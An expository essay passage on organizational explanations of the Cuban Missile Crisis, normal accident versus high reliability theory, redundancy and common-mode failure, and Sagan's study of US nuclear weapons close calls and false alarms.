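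The Air Force did make the strike larger, because it believed strongly in destroying air defences before sending pilots against other targets. But Kennedy contributed too. The notes of 21 October record that he agreed a strike should probably include Cuba's fighters and bombers. Taylor told the Chiefs that Kennedy wanted to "do the whole job" if he struck at all, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

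A narrower version of Allison's claim survives, that the planners' methods determined how a strike looked to the president. The Chiefs wanted a strike, and *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* records Taylor reporting that they strongly favoured military action. Model III would predict that they would make it look easy. Instead, their estimates of the aircraft needed kept growing, and Taylor told his colleagues, "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen." Some civilian advisers suspected that the Air Force was inflating the strike to force Kennedy into an invasion, but this would not explain Taylor's annoyance, so standard planning methods are the better explanation.

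### The blockade

Allison's boldest claim about the blockade was that the Navy disobeyed the president. On 23 October, the British ambassador suggested intercepting Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time. Kennedy agreed, and published accounts said that the Navy protested but complied. Allison doubted that it had complied. Three days later, the Navy boarded a freighter, the *Marucla*, 180 miles northeast of Nassau, after following it overnight. Allison calculated that the American destroyer must have been waiting 500 miles from Cuba, on what he took to be the Navy's original line, and concluded that the line had never moved.

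The tapes show that the original plan was for a line about 800 miles out, and that Kennedy changed the distance to 500 miles despite McNamara's objections. The destroyer was where it should have been if the Navy had obeyed, but Allison read its position as a sign of disobedience. He had written that a "serious organizational orientation makes one suspicious" of the published story, and this suspicion led him to reject it even though it was true.

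The clash between McNamara and Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, is better established, though the details vary. In Allison's version, McNamara asked what the Navy would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved a manual of regulations and shouted, "It's all in there." The 1999 edition relies on another account, in which McNamara asked why two destroyers were so far from the line. Anderson explained that they were holding down a Soviet submarine. McNamara thought this might start a war, but Anderson treated it as ordinary naval practice.

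Some of the danger came from a civilian leader's improvisation rather than from the Navy or an old routine. On 23 October, McNamara arranged a new way of signalling to submarines, by dropping small depth charges that were meant to be harmless. Kennedy apparently did not know that at least one of the submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. When he suggested delaying an attack on a submarine, McNamara argued that the delay could lead to the loss of an American ship, and Kennedy gave way.

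Dobbs's *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) corrects the account of another famous episode. On 24 October, after hearing that Soviet ships had stopped short of the quarantine line, Rusk remarked that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets had blinked. Allison and Zelikow argued that Kennedy had prevented a dawn interception of the *Kimovsk*, which was carrying missiles, by pulling the line in. Beam reports in *Facts are a Casualty of Missile Crisis* that Dobbs used naval intelligence logs to show that the *Kimovsk* had turned back the day before and was nowhere near the American ships, so moving the line prevented no clash with it. But the correction also gives Model II some support, because the ExCom spent a tense morning preparing for an encounter that was no longer going to happen.

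### Soviet routines

Some of the best evidence for Model II comes from the Soviet side. Soviet planners hid the missiles skilfully on the voyage and in the ports, but crews then built the launch sites in the open. They also brought one spare missile for every two launchers. An analyst using Model I might find the spares alarming, since the crews would have little chance to reload unless they fired first. Allison and Zelikow's simpler explanation is that the crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had spare missiles and had never camouflaged a site under construction. Heitchue (2022) also attributes the exposed sites to standard procedure.

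Routine was only part of the reason Soviet crews left the missile sites uncamouflaged. They had orders to be ready by early November, and working under netting in the heat would have slowed them down. Within days of Kennedy's speech, they were covering equipment with nets and painted canvas, which shows they could change their practice quickly when they had a reason to.

The anti-aircraft missiles are a harder case. Allison and Zelikow believe that Khrushchev wanted them in place early to stop U-2s from finding the launch sites, but that this purpose never got into the units' orders, which were to fire only if attacked. Soviet air defences observed Heyser's flight on 14 October and did nothing. On 27 October, when Khrushchev was looking for a way out, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down Anderson's plane without asking Moscow. If this account is right, the units acted against Khrushchev's wishes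 both times. Holland, however, says that under the Soviet plan these missiles were only for defence against air attack, in which case the units did what Moscow wanted when they let Heyser's plane pass.

Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, and this is the part of the crisis most relevant to deterrence theory. The Americans learned of the weapons only late in the crisis. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but Soviet commanders saw little reason to reveal an advantage in battle. General Anatoli Gribkov, who inspected the forces there, later wrote that "arcane theories of deterrence mattered less to us" than protecting exposed troops. Soviet leaders insisted that nobody use the weapons without Moscow's approval, but the weapons had no locks or codes to enforce this.

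Scholars still disagree about why Khrushchev sent the missiles, even with Soviet files open. Allison and Zelikow emphasize his plan to force the West out of Berlin. A defender of this explanation acknowledges, in a review essay for H-Diplo (an online network of diplomatic historians), that two other scholars call it "by far the least plausible" because no document or testimony supports it. Several reasonable motives are consistent with Model I, and the archives have not yet shown which one was decisive.

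### Does Kennedy's control count against the models?

Bernstein (2000) argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revised edition neither explains the crisis nor solves some of the conceptual problems of the first edition. Allison and Zelikow partly concede that it does not explain the crisis, since they warn general readers not to expect a confident account of what happened. For example, a president's decision, distrust among his officials and a rule about clouds together produced the U-2 delay, and the book has no method for deciding how much each contributed.

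Kennedy's conduct counts against Allison's stronger claims. Allison had written that leaders can disturb large organizations but not substantially control them. Kennedy chose the blockade when the Chiefs wanted a strike, moved the Navy's line and decided which ships to let through. This supports Krasner's view that a president who cares about a decision can dominate it, and it fits poorly with Model III, which predicts that the outcome will often be a compromise nobody intended. Recent historians are less impressed by Kennedy's decisions. According to Bunk's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the historian Serhii Plokhy is more interested in the leaders' "ideological hubris". But that criticism concerns the leaders' judgement and does not show that they lacked control.

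Even Kennedy's close attention had limits. He foresaw that Khrushchev would bring up the Jupiter missiles and asked the State Department to prepare Turkey for their removal. When Khrushchev did so on 27 October, the department had only consulted American ambassadors, because it had made the request part of its own plan, which would take months or years. Kennedy also wanted to ensure that nobody would fire the Jupiters without his permission, even after a Soviet attack on them, but the Joint Chiefs opposed any further steps. He could follow individual Soviet ships by name, but the alert he ordered on 22 October involved thousands of nuclear weapons, and he could not have followed the accidents and false alarms among those forces as closely.

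## Can good organization make a hazardous technology safe?

Kennedy had to trust the organizations that handled nuclear weapons to prevent accidents. Researchers studying whether large organizations can do such work safely looked mostly at civilian plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. By the early 1990s, they had developed two opposing theories. According to normal accident theory, serious accidents are unavoidable in certain kinds of system. According to high reliability theory, good design, training, redundancy and culture can make hazardous organizations nearly free of serious accidents. Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear forces.

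### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the fact that any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Designers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw and defeat these safeguards.

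Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a hazardous technology more dangerous. Interactive complexity means the parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. For instance, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can cause puzzling symptoms elsewhere. Tight coupling means one event quickly forces the next, with little slack to stop the sequence and correct the problem.

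Organizations can usually manage complexity or tight coupling alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, because a failure in one part quickly brings down others, but engineers can understand what is happening. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators face failures they don't understand and have no time to work out. Perrow put nuclear plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons and military early warning in this group.

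At Three Mile Island, one circuit of water cooled the reactor and a second carried the heat away. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps in the second circuit stopped. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their pipes. The reactor circuit overheated, and within seconds a relief valve opened to release the pressure. It should then have closed, but it stuck open. A newly installed light on the control panel made the valve appear closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

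Cooling water now drained out through the open valve. Steam pockets formed in the reactor circuit and raised the reading on a water gauge, so the operators thought they had too much water. They followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling, which made things worse. More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not realized what was wrong. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

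In Perrow's theory, tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complex systems need decentralized control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both at once. He concluded that society should abandon the most dangerous systems, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

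Perrow applied the term "system accident" only to unforeseen combinations of this kind. He accepted that most accidents have simpler causes and are preventable. He didn't count the *Challenger* explosion, the Bhopal gas leak or the Chernobyl disaster as system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. This narrows the theory considerably, since it leaves out three of the most famous technological disasters of the 1980s.

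### High reliability organizations

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work and seemed to fail far less often than expected. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. *High reliability organizations* quotes Sagan's summary of the group's view, that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". The group did not think that people in the organizations they studied were unusually rational.

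Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize the theory but give a clear list of its four conditions:

- Leaders give safety a high priority alongside performance, and the whole organization agrees on this.
- The organization makes extensive use of redundancy, so that backups and cross-checks catch individual failures.
- People close to the work have authority to act, and a strong culture and constant training guide how they use it.
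- The organization learns from accidents, errors and near misses.

The third condition is meant to solve Perrow's problem of central and local control. If everyone has absorbed the same priorities, leaders can let a junior person decide and still expect the decision they would have made themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations on ships where jets take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so, many were about 20 years old, and everyone was constantly learning a job, teaching one, or both. The researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and faced no penalty for being wrong. They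 had expected a rigid hierarchy.

The crews also checked one another's work. To stop a landing plane, they had to set four separate engines for its weight and speed, and as many as a dozen people listened as others repeated the settings. By April 1987, planes had landed on the carrier *Enterprise* this way 250,000 times, which required about a million settings. There was no record of the ship losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years.

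Air traffic controllers achieved good results by keeping aircraft about five miles apart, which left time to correct a mistake, and by having managers keep a second watch over their work. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts looks back on 30 years of this research. She reports that across the organizations she and her colleagues first studied, decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work, but in emergencies they passed to whoever knew most, regardless of rank.

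Naval aviation became safer. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the Navy had far fewer aircraft by 2015, and it had also introduced angled decks and better landing aids, so good organization can't explain the whole decline. Good organization was also expensive. When one carrier lost two weeks of training to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to its crew and equipment rise.

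### The arithmetic of redundancy

High reliability theorists put much of their trust in redundancy, and simple probability seems to support them. If two independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, both fail once in 10,000 trials (0.01 × 0.01). A third such safeguard reduces this to once in a million.

The result depends on the word "independent". A common-mode failure is a single cause that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Let p be the chance that a safeguard fails, and β the share of failures that come from a cause common to all of them. The chance that both of two safeguards fail is then roughly

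βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 1% and β is one-tenth, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925. This is about eleven times the probability given by the simple calculation. Adding a third safeguard hardly helps in this case, because it reduces the probability only to about one in 1,000.

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, Jones (2025) gives one-tenth as the typical share of failures that have a common cause. Adding backups cannot reduce the total risk below the risk of the common cause, so he recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and keeping backups apart. The share can be much higher. O'Connor, in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, cites estimates that common causes account for 20% to 80% of the time that reactor safety systems are unavailable. He also describes an Eastern Air Lines flight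 that lost all three engines because each had leaked oil through missing seals.

People in an organization may make the same mistake because they share a belief. A second operator at Three Mile Island with the same training would probably have misread the same gauge.

### When extra safeguards backfire

In the calculation above, a further backup is nearly useless but harmless. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can backfire in three ways. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites.

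An extra safeguard can itself cause a common-mode failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an airliner, in which each added engine is a backup but could also catch fire. Sagan supposed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, about 0.8% with two and about 1.2% with three, so two engines are safest. Boeing used an analysis of this kind in choosing two engines for its 777. Dulac and colleagues recount a similar case at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of metal that designers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

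Sagan's second mechanism, social shirking, applies to people but not to machines such as backup pumps. A guard who knows that others are on duty may pay less attention. The third is overcompensation, in which people feel safer and take more risks. Sagan cited research finding that childproof caps on aspirin bottles had led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles within reach.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, agreed that guards are not like machine parts. He added other problems, such as tired guards working overtime and hurried background checks on recruits. But Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's results depended on numbers nobody had measured. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn kept the starting figure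 but multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard responds effectively.

| Number of guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan: subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Bunn: multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

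In Sagan's version, a third guard makes the site less secure, and six guards are useless. In Bunn's second version, adding guards keeps improving security. Bunn also gave reasons guards might be more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force could also require two people to be present for every critical task, making it harder for one traitor to do serious damage.

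Bunn's argument about guards was stronger than Sagan's, since many sites employ large guard forces and it is hard to believe that six people protect a site less well than one. But Sagan's more general point still holds. Anyone who adds a safeguard has to ask how it could cause a failure and how people will behave once they rely on it. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot show how real guards behave. Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

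### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the two rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA officials had followed their safety rules. This was more worrying than the explanation many people had given, that officials had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

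Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, though the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers studied it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned about the cold. They lacked the kind of data that NASA's procedures required, so the company's managers voted to go ahead.

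Sagan thought this explanation did not account for why nobody insisted on more time or on waiting for a warmer afternoon. He saw the decision as a case of overcompensation. Thiokol's managers at first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first did not. But the cold affected both rings. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since years of accepting damage to one ring would have encouraged people to rely on the other.

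NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 in a similar way. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades, and managers treated the piece that fatally damaged *Columbia* as another familiar case. Dulac and colleagues report that at any given time the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to fly with unresolved problems in critical parts. Before the accident, NASA had also given shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to an important launch. In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, Marais (2005) attributes such drift to delayed feedback, since managers can measure performance at once but a decline in safety may stay hidden for years.

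This is a serious problem for the fourth condition of high reliability theory. NASA did learn from its flights, but it wrongly concluded from repeated success that the damage was harmless.

### Objections to both theories

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that both theories confuse reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its designers intended, while a safe system does not cause harm. Accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, and people can work very reliably toward goals that make an accident more likely. The always/never dilemma reflects this difference, since a missile that always launches on command is reliable but not necessarily safe.

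Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity, but argue that engineers have better and cheaper methods, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or removing unnecessary connections between parts. These changes make a system simpler, so accidents are not inevitable just because a technology is hazardous. Perrow also recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence can't remove the hazard altogether, but it can loosen the coupling, for example by allowing more time before a launch.

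They also object that accident records do not match Perrow's classification. Mining is dangerous though he rated it as fairly simple, airlines are very safe, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, there would still be about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one.

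That reply shows why a theory of rare but inevitable accidents is very hard to refute. Any accident can be taken as evidence that the system was complex and tightly coupled, and a system without one may just not have had its accident yet. Perrow admitted in his book that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents, and saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Even sympathetic readers applied his categories differently. Rochlin and colleagues listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents, but Perrow said they were not system accidents. The remedy is to measure complexity and coupling without looking at the accident record. Perrow reports that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did this for petrochemical plants in 1999 and found support for the theory.

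Most studies by high reliability theorists still begin by picking organizations that researchers already consider reliable, as Roberts acknowledges. Researchers who study only successes can't tell whether organizations that failed had the same training and culture. Perrow criticized accident investigators for the reverse mistake of blaming whatever conditions they find at a failed plant without checking whether safe plants have them too.

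The chosen organizations may also have had unusually favourable circumstances. Dulac and colleagues point out that the carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Air traffic control exists mainly to keep aircraft safe, and its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes apart. On this view, its good record supports Perrow's theory. The criticism does not cover the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which Roberts lists among the original three organizations, because Perrow considered nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled.

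Dulac and colleagues go further and suggest that carriers do worse under the stress of combat, but their evidence is poor. One of their two examples is the grounding of the *Enterprise*, which Rochlin and colleagues say happened off San Diego around the time of a difficult exercise. The other involved a cruiser rather than a carrier, the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's record of nuclear near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or strong defences. To tell which, a researcher needs to know not just how many near misses there were, but what stopped each one, whether a safeguard helped to cause it, and whether the organization changed its practices afterwards. Finding this out usually requires internal records that were never meant for outsiders.

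## What did Sagan find in the records of US nuclear forces?

For *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan searched formerly classified records for close calls, events that could have led to an accidental detonation or a mistaken launch but did not. His publisher, Princeton University Press, says an "apparently excellent safety record" had led scholars, officials and the public to trust nuclear weapons as a lasting deterrent. Sagan wanted to know how much of that record was due to good organization and how much to luck.

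Sagan chose American nuclear forces partly because normal accident theory seemed unlikely to hold there. Course slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, list his reasons. No nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and preventing accidental war was a high priority for American leaders. The armed forces also isolate, train and discipline their members, which should make them more reliable than civilians. Secrecy makes failures hard for a researcher to find. If safeguards backfired even in these well-funded commands, they would probably backfire elsewhere.

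If the high reliability theorists are right, the records should show that backups caught errors and that each scare made the organization safer. Normal accident theory implies that safeguards sometimes caused trouble themselves, and that officials learned less than they should have because they had careers and budgets to protect.

### The alert of October 1962

On 22 October 1962, American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. Two days later Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2. Kennedy meant the alert to deter the Soviet Union, but it also put nuclear weapons in unfamiliar places and brought unfinished equipment into use. Some peacetime operations went on as before.

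At 4 a.m. on 26 October, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas long-range missile over the Pacific. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account. The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis. Crews were putting nuclear warheads on the missiles around it, but they left this one in its test configuration and fired it without further orders from Washington. The launch is better evidence of poor control than of a narrow escape from war, because the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of close calls draws heavily on Sagan's book, however, assumes that Soviet observers were watching and could not have known it was a test.

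The stray U-2 was more dangerous. On the night of 26 October, a pilot left Alaska on a new route over the North Pole to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. U-2 pilots had orders to stay 100 miles from Soviet airspace, but this one could check his position only by sextant, and the northern lights prevented good readings. He strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down. As he ran out of fuel on the way back, American F-102A fighters took off to escort him and keep the Soviet planes out of American airspace. The F-102As carried nuclear missiles, which each pilot could fire at his own discretion. The 100-mile rule had failed, and only the pilots' restraint and the U-2's escape prevented a fight.

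The crew of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber had made a similar mistake that August, when they got lost in the Arctic and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Commanders decided to switch to a less provocative route, but they had not issued the orders by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis.

At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a safeguard caused a false alarm. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the region. The alarm at Volk Field was wired wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed F-106A fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they thought a war had begun. After a call to Duluth revealed the error, someone drove out from the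 command centre and stopped the planes as they started down the runway.

The planes in this story were fighters meant to destroy Soviet bombers over North America, as Beach Combing (2014) points out in *Did a Minnesota Bear Almost Cause World War III?*, although popular versions describe bombers leaving for Russia because of a bear. The bear is also doubtful, since that explanation came out years later and the climber may have been an airman returning late. But a pilot who waited on the tarmac that night said in MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* that it was "serious business". The most likely disaster was a nuclear explosion in the air that destroyed an airliner or one of the many American bombers then flying. Sagan told Racket, for *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, that each fighter had a single pilot, and that only the pilot's determination and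 training prevented the weapon's use.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers deliberately bypassed a safeguard against unauthorized launch. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, wanted the first Minuteman missiles ready to fire, although Boeing's technicians had not finished testing them. Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, an Air Force history, recounts that Power told Colonel Burton Andrus to find a way to launch them. Andrus's staff had to "kluge the system", and the first missile went on alert on 27 October. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, no armed guards were free to bring the launch codes and equipment from their separate store, so the staff kept everything in the silo, where one person could have launched an armed missile. Nobody is known to have tried, but the danger was similar to one that worried Kennedy that same week, that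 someone would fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey without his permission.

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Six days earlier, Kennedy had promised a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile was launched from Cuba.

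Two checks should have caught the mistake. Overlapping radars could have shown that Moorestown was wrong, but they were not operating. Another facility normally told the station when satellites would pass, but it had been reassigned because of the crisis. NORAD alerted its whole command. The main remaining check was to wait and see whether a bomb exploded, and 9:02 passed with no explosion. That evening the new radar station at Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it trusted more. By the time NORAD's commander heard about it, nothing had landed, and officers gave the warning little credence. Nobody took an irrevocable step in either case.

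### The bomber at Thule

Three radar stations, at Thule in Greenland, in Alaska and in England, watched for Soviet missiles. On 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters lost contact with all three and with NORAD. The lines were supposed to be independent, so SAC's commander, Thomas Power, had to consider that an enemy had cut them. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. A B-52 flying near Thule then served as a useful backup when its crew reached the station by radio and reported that there had been no attack. The cause was a common-mode failure: all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

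On 21 January 1968, a B-52 on the same kind of duty near Thule caught fire. According to PS Audio's *Command and Control*, the fire began when the navigator's cushions blocked a heating vent. The crew bailed out before they could contact headquarters, and the plane, carrying four nuclear bombs, flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice seven miles away. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

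If there had been a nuclear explosion near Thule, SAC might well have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked the base. SAC could check on Thule by direct radio, by a radio link through the bomber, and by a "bomb alarm", a sensor that turned a light red at command posts when it detected a nuclear flash. The explosion would have cut both radio links and turned the light red, exactly as a Soviet strike would. Officers would have had little reason to suspect an accident, because the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed none near Thule. The bomb alarm could also be triggered without an explosion. During the power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, circuit errors turned two of the lights red in different cities.

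It is harder to judge how close the bombs came to a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that designers could not then guarantee such weapons would be safe if their conventional explosives went off by accident. But at Thule the explosives did go off, and there was no nuclear explosion. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein warns that alarmist accounts of such accidents generally exaggerate this danger, while official ones usually dismiss it entirely. Thule is stronger evidence for Sagan's other claim, that a backup link had created a way for all three signals to be wrong together. The United States responded to the crash by ending its airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

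### False attacks in 1979 and 1980

At 8:50 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The time of the alarm does not fit a famous story, repeated in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report this attack.

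A test scenario had got into the live warning system. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the relevant satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. They declared the alarm false in less than six minutes. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that mistakes had been made but that "the systems worked as designed". He also wrote that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without warning all concerned.

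False attacks appeared again the following spring, from a different cause. Brown's next report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes the sequence. On 28 May, a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June, it showed two missiles and then 200, and within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display that day, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. Officers convened an emergency conference, which led Pacific Command to launch its own airborne command post. The conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began.

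NORAD's screens had shown nothing unusual, because they received their data by another route. A small computer sent the other centres routine messages with zeros in the field for the number of missiles, and it had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. Technicians changed the program to catch this error, but on 6 June it happened again and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious". He faced another form of the always/never dilemma, because he wanted to stop false alarms from causing rash action but also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning.

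The alarms ended safely because the sensors gave independent evidence. Sagan argued that this check could have failed if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) describes a real test on 14 March 1980. Sensors detected two missiles launched near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held an emergency conference for five minutes, until both missiles landed in the Soviet Union.

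Such a coincidence would be rare if the two events were unrelated. For example, if 20 launches a year each looked threatening for ten minutes (these numbers are invented), a 30-minute computer fault at a random time would overlap with one of them in about one case in 650. But events are less independent in a crisis, when both sides move their forces and use new equipment. At Moorestown, a test tape and a satellite happened to coincide within days of the alert.

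### Why did the organizations learn so little?

Sagan found that American forces learned from some close calls, but usually corrected the specific fault and left the conditions that had made it dangerous. NORAD, for example, launched fighters after the November alarm but not after the one in June. Yet eleven years after Volk Field, a faulty alarm could still send nuclear crews to their planes in a crisis. According to Robertson's review, *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used an alert in October 1973 as a benchmark. During that alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at a Michigan air base accidentally set off the whole base's alarms, and B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer recalled them.

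One reason is that officials found it easier to blame a part or a person than the design of the system. The 1979 alarm occurred when test software moved into the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce, but Pentagon briefings led newspapers to report that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Officials attributed the June alarms mainly to a failed chip that cost 46 cents, though they also mentioned the design of the messages. Replacing the chip would not have changed a design in which one small error turned a routine message into a warning of attack.

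Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had also asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of money. It got a separate test system only after the failures had reached the newspapers and Congress. Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but would pursue repairs with "a minimum of publicity", because false alarms could weaken Soviet respect for American forces. His own memo was frank, so secrecy toward the public did not always mean self-deception inside the government. But his instruction to limit publicity looks unwise, because it removed some of the outside pressure that made repairs happen.

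Secrecy also often kept information from the engineers who needed it to make nuclear weapons safer. Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, reviews later research by the journalist Eric Schlosser, who obtained a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. People who witnessed mishaps had reason not to report them, since they or their unit could be blamed.

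Leaders could therefore remain confident because they did not know what had happened. In 1988, Kennedy's former adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote that the risk of nuclear war had been small given "the prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders". The Malmstrom staff drew a similar lesson from their own success. According to Hallsell, Andrus later said that skilled airmen could get the better of any weapon system. The success of the improvised alert also helped persuade the secretary of defense to authorize a force of 1,000 Minutemen.

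### Does a close call show fragility or working safeguards?

In his first memo, Brown was reassured that people and backup sensors had caught the error, whereas Sagan's book treats the same alarm as a sign of an organization that had convinced itself it was safe. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim*, sides with Brown and takes a Senate investigation as proof that the false warnings did not come close to causing a war. According to the UNESP slides, Sagan himself saw a "catch-22" in using near-accidents as evidence. A critic can count every near-accident Sagan finds as another success for the safeguards.

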